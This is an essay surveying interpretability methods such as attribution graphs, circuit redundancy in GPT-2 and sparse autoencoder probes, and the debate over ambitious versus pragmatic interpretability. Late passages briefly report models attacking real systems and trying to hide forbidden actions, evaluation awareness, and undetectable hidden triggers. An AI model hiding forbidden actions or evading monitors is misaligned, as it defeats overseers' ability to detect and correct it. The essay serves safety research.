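A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and reproduce the outputs of the neurons at that layer and later ones. They then hold the attention weights and the factors that rescale activations fixed at their values for the prompt under study, so that each feature's effect on a later feature is its activation times the weight of their connection. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 adds 3 to the later feature's input, and all such contributions sum exactly to the total. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error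 nodes", which nobody can interpret.

The result is an attribution graph, which shows how the prompt affects one output token through features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes to a tenth of the original, but also reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

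The graph contained both kinds of path. In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Alongside it ran a shortcut from "Dallas" towards the answer. The graph describes the transcoder-based substitute, so the researchers tested its predictions by changing activations in Haiku itself:

- Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected a group that promotes capitals in general. The model then named other state capitals.
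- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes capitals and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model produce words that aren't capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects. The changes in output are the strongest evidence. Their technique forces some of the effects on other features to match the graph, so agreement between those effects and the graph can be trivial.

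The coarse-grained methods could also help explain this answer. The first four results in the table illustrate what an analyst might find, and only the last was measured.

| Method | Result | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Illustration: "Dallas" and "capital" get most of the credit for "Austin" | Which words the answer depends on | Whether the model worked out the state |
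| Probe | Illustration: a probe predicts "Texas" from a middle layer | The state is decodable there | Whether later layers use it |
| Concept intervention | Illustration: moving the activation from the average for Texan cities to the average for Californian ones gives "Sacramento" | The direction affects the answer | Whether the direction stands for the state or for its capital |
| Training-data attribution | Illustration: documents about Texas and its cities rank highest | Which documents probably shaped the answer | How the model combined the facts |
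| Attribution graph with interventions | Measured: the effects listed above | A path through "Texas" contributes to the answer | Where the model learned the facts |

The concept intervention comes closest to the graph, and swapping Texas for California is an example. Someone who already suspected the intermediate step could have tested it this way without building a graph. But the averages for Texan and Californian cities may also differ in how strongly they suggest "Austin" or "Sacramento". If so, the intervention would change the answer even if the model never represented the state. The graph separates "Texas" from "say Austin", and it also revealed the shortcut, which an analyst testing only the Texas step would have missed.

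### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say circuit analysis gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in the published examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they checked whether Haiku plans its rhymes in advance, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. For the other poems, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan the rhyme or the transcoder missed the features.

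The substitute's accuracy is limited too. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the neurons with the largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on 50% of prompts. That test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for all text is probably higher. For an individual graph, the error nodes make the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

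The graph also doesn't show why the model moved particular information between tokens, because the method fixes the attention weights. When the test model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. The researchers suspect that it acted mainly through the attention weights, which the graph does not explain.

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, but the same transcoder can then be used for many prompts. The human labour recurs with each prompt, because a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people group and label them by hand. Anthropic estimated in its March 2025 summary of the research that this takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. AI agents can probably do much of this work now. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe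 replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, so the method is no longer confined to one company.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

For the input (1, 1, 1), the toy network has two circuits that each give the right output, x1 → h1 → y and x2 → h1 → y. Together they use three connections and share one, h1 → y, so their overlap is 1/3. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could explain the same behaviour even in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

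Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2. Their main task was completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in at least one set. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. The number of connections common to all sets kept shrinking as more sets were compared, up to 20. Another good set had only three connections, and when any one of the three was ruled out, other good sets could still be found.

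Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that the model's computation is spread over overlapping, partly redundant mechanisms. The first claim seems safe, but the second is less certain, because a set of connections that can do the task alone need not be what the full network relies on. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found that a large image network with random weights contained a subnetwork that classified photographs about as well as a smaller trained network, which suggests that a search over enough subnetworks can partly create the ability it finds.

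Another of their results supports this conclusion. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Yet the remaining connections included 93% of the second set, which achieves perfect accuracy on its own. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the other connections interfere once the first set is removed. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would be a useful control.

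Before relying on a circuit, an analyst can apply the three criteria in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024): the circuit preserves the behaviour, the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and all the circuit's parts are necessary. The circuit x2 → h1 → y fails the first because it gives the right output on only six of the toy network's eight inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting circuits without measuring how much they change when the data or settings change slightly. One way to measure this is to repeat the search on resampled prompts and report how much the resulting circuits overlap.

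### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Sparse autoencoder features can also replace raw activations in coarse-grained work. A probe that uses a few named features should be easier to read, and Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, expected it to work better on new kinds of data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that this expectation mostly turned out to be false. In a March 2025 post, the team had reported that ordinary linear probes for harmful user requests were almost perfect even on data from new sources, and that probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse.

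Two other comparisons from 2025 had similar results. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels or distribution shift. Autoencoder probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma models and for steering the models towards them. The difference of means was among the best detectors, prompting was the best way to steer, and sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either.

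An autoencoder computes its features from the activation, which helps explain these results. The features can't contain more information than the activation does, and they usually contain less because reconstruction is imperfect. The comparisons also used concepts that the researchers had already named. The features are still useful for suggesting what to look for, as in the hidden-objective audit.

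An analyst with thousands of features needs to know which ones affect the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution methods can identify them. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, and used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to divide credit for the probe's output among the features. They then strengthened each of 116 features and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

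With a nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods predicted whether a feature would push the output towards "wonderful" or "awful". In a separate test on edited sentences, the attributions were fairly good at picking out features that changed when the researchers added a positive or negative clause (AUROC 0.79), but near chance when the researchers deleted a sentiment word (0.52).

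Part of the mismatch arises because the attributions explain the probe's output, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2's. SHAP's attributions could therefore be correct for the probe and still fail this test. But an analyst who ranks features with a probe and then makes claims about the model is also treating the probe's output as a guide to the model's. The remedy is to ablate the top-ranked features and measure the effect on the model's own output.

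### How much understanding to aim for

Google DeepMind's team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal because progress was too hard to measure. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing how low the error had to be for them to be useful. The team now prefers proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have measurable results. Its main example is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered an urgent question without circuit analysis. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complex methods only after these have failed.

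A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move, shifting from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey argues that the need for such work is growing. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read text may miss more. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Because these questions are about particular events, a partial account of the model's mechanisms can answer them.

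Full reverse engineering is most justified when the claim is that a model will *never* do something. Suppose someone gives the toy network two more inputs, x4 and x5, and subtracts 10 × ReLU(x4 + x5 − 1) from y. If both are off in every test, their gradients are 0, ablating them changes nothing, and switching on either one alone has no effect. An attribution graph of a tested input would also miss what happens when both are on, but reading the weights would reveal it immediately.

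For a language model, reading the weights is much harder. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one obstacle, which is that weights can connect unrelated features. If one feature writes along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature reads along (0.6, 0.8), the connection between them is 0.6, even if the two are never active together and the connection does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues are still studying such connections in a one-layer model.

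Supporters of the ambitious programme also object to proxy tasks themselves. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat easier black-box methods on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not it produced any understanding. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post added that scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have specified their uses in advance. The objection has some merit, because a proxy task can reward only uses that someone has already thought of, but it doesn't show how to tell whether understanding is improving.

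Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks the ambitious goal is closer than either side assumes. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the image network that had seemed most tangled, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

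In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of functions are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without a transcoder and its error nodes. He calls the figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what activates a neuron doesn't establish what it does to the output, and interpretable neurons can still form several circuits for the same behaviour.

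Evidence could therefore settle much of the dispute. Cammarata and the researchers who build sparse autoencoders disagree about whether neurons are good units of analysis, and it would help to test predictions about what happens when a neuron or a feature is changed. The pragmatists and their critics disagree about whether success on today's tasks will carry over to future models, and about what kind of claim safety requires. Partial methods can explain a single incident, but no current method can rule out a hidden trigger in a large model.

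### When to move from a coarse method to circuits

Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems, so no accepted rule exists. On the evidence so far, the move is reasonable when all of these conditions hold:

- Two explanations fit every result that coarse methods can provide but predict different behaviour on inputs that matter. "The model works out the state" and "the model memorised the answer" are an example.
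- Changing the input and rerunning the model can't decide between them, because the relevant inputs are too numerous, too dangerous to try or unknown.
- A concept intervention has failed, or has worked without showing whether its direction carries the intended concept or something that accompanies it.
- The behaviour is narrow and repeatable, ideally a choice between two tokens after a short prompt. A long agent run first has to be reduced to a few decisive tokens.
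- The analyst can read and change the model's activations, and either has a suitable transcoder or can work with heads or neurons.
- Someone will act differently depending on the answer, such as by changing the training data or delaying a release.

A monitor rarely meets the first condition, since a probe only has to flag the right cases. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help doesn't meet it either, because running the model with a higher income shows this directly. If there is no hypothesis yet, starting with the Jacobian lens or a search of the training data takes less work than circuit analysis.

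The time set aside for circuit analysis should cover the checks as well as the search. The minimum checks are interventions on the original model, tests on new prompts, a second search that penalises reuse of the first circuit, and the same search on a network with random weights. If an analyst has time only for the search, a concept intervention with proper controls is a better use of that time.
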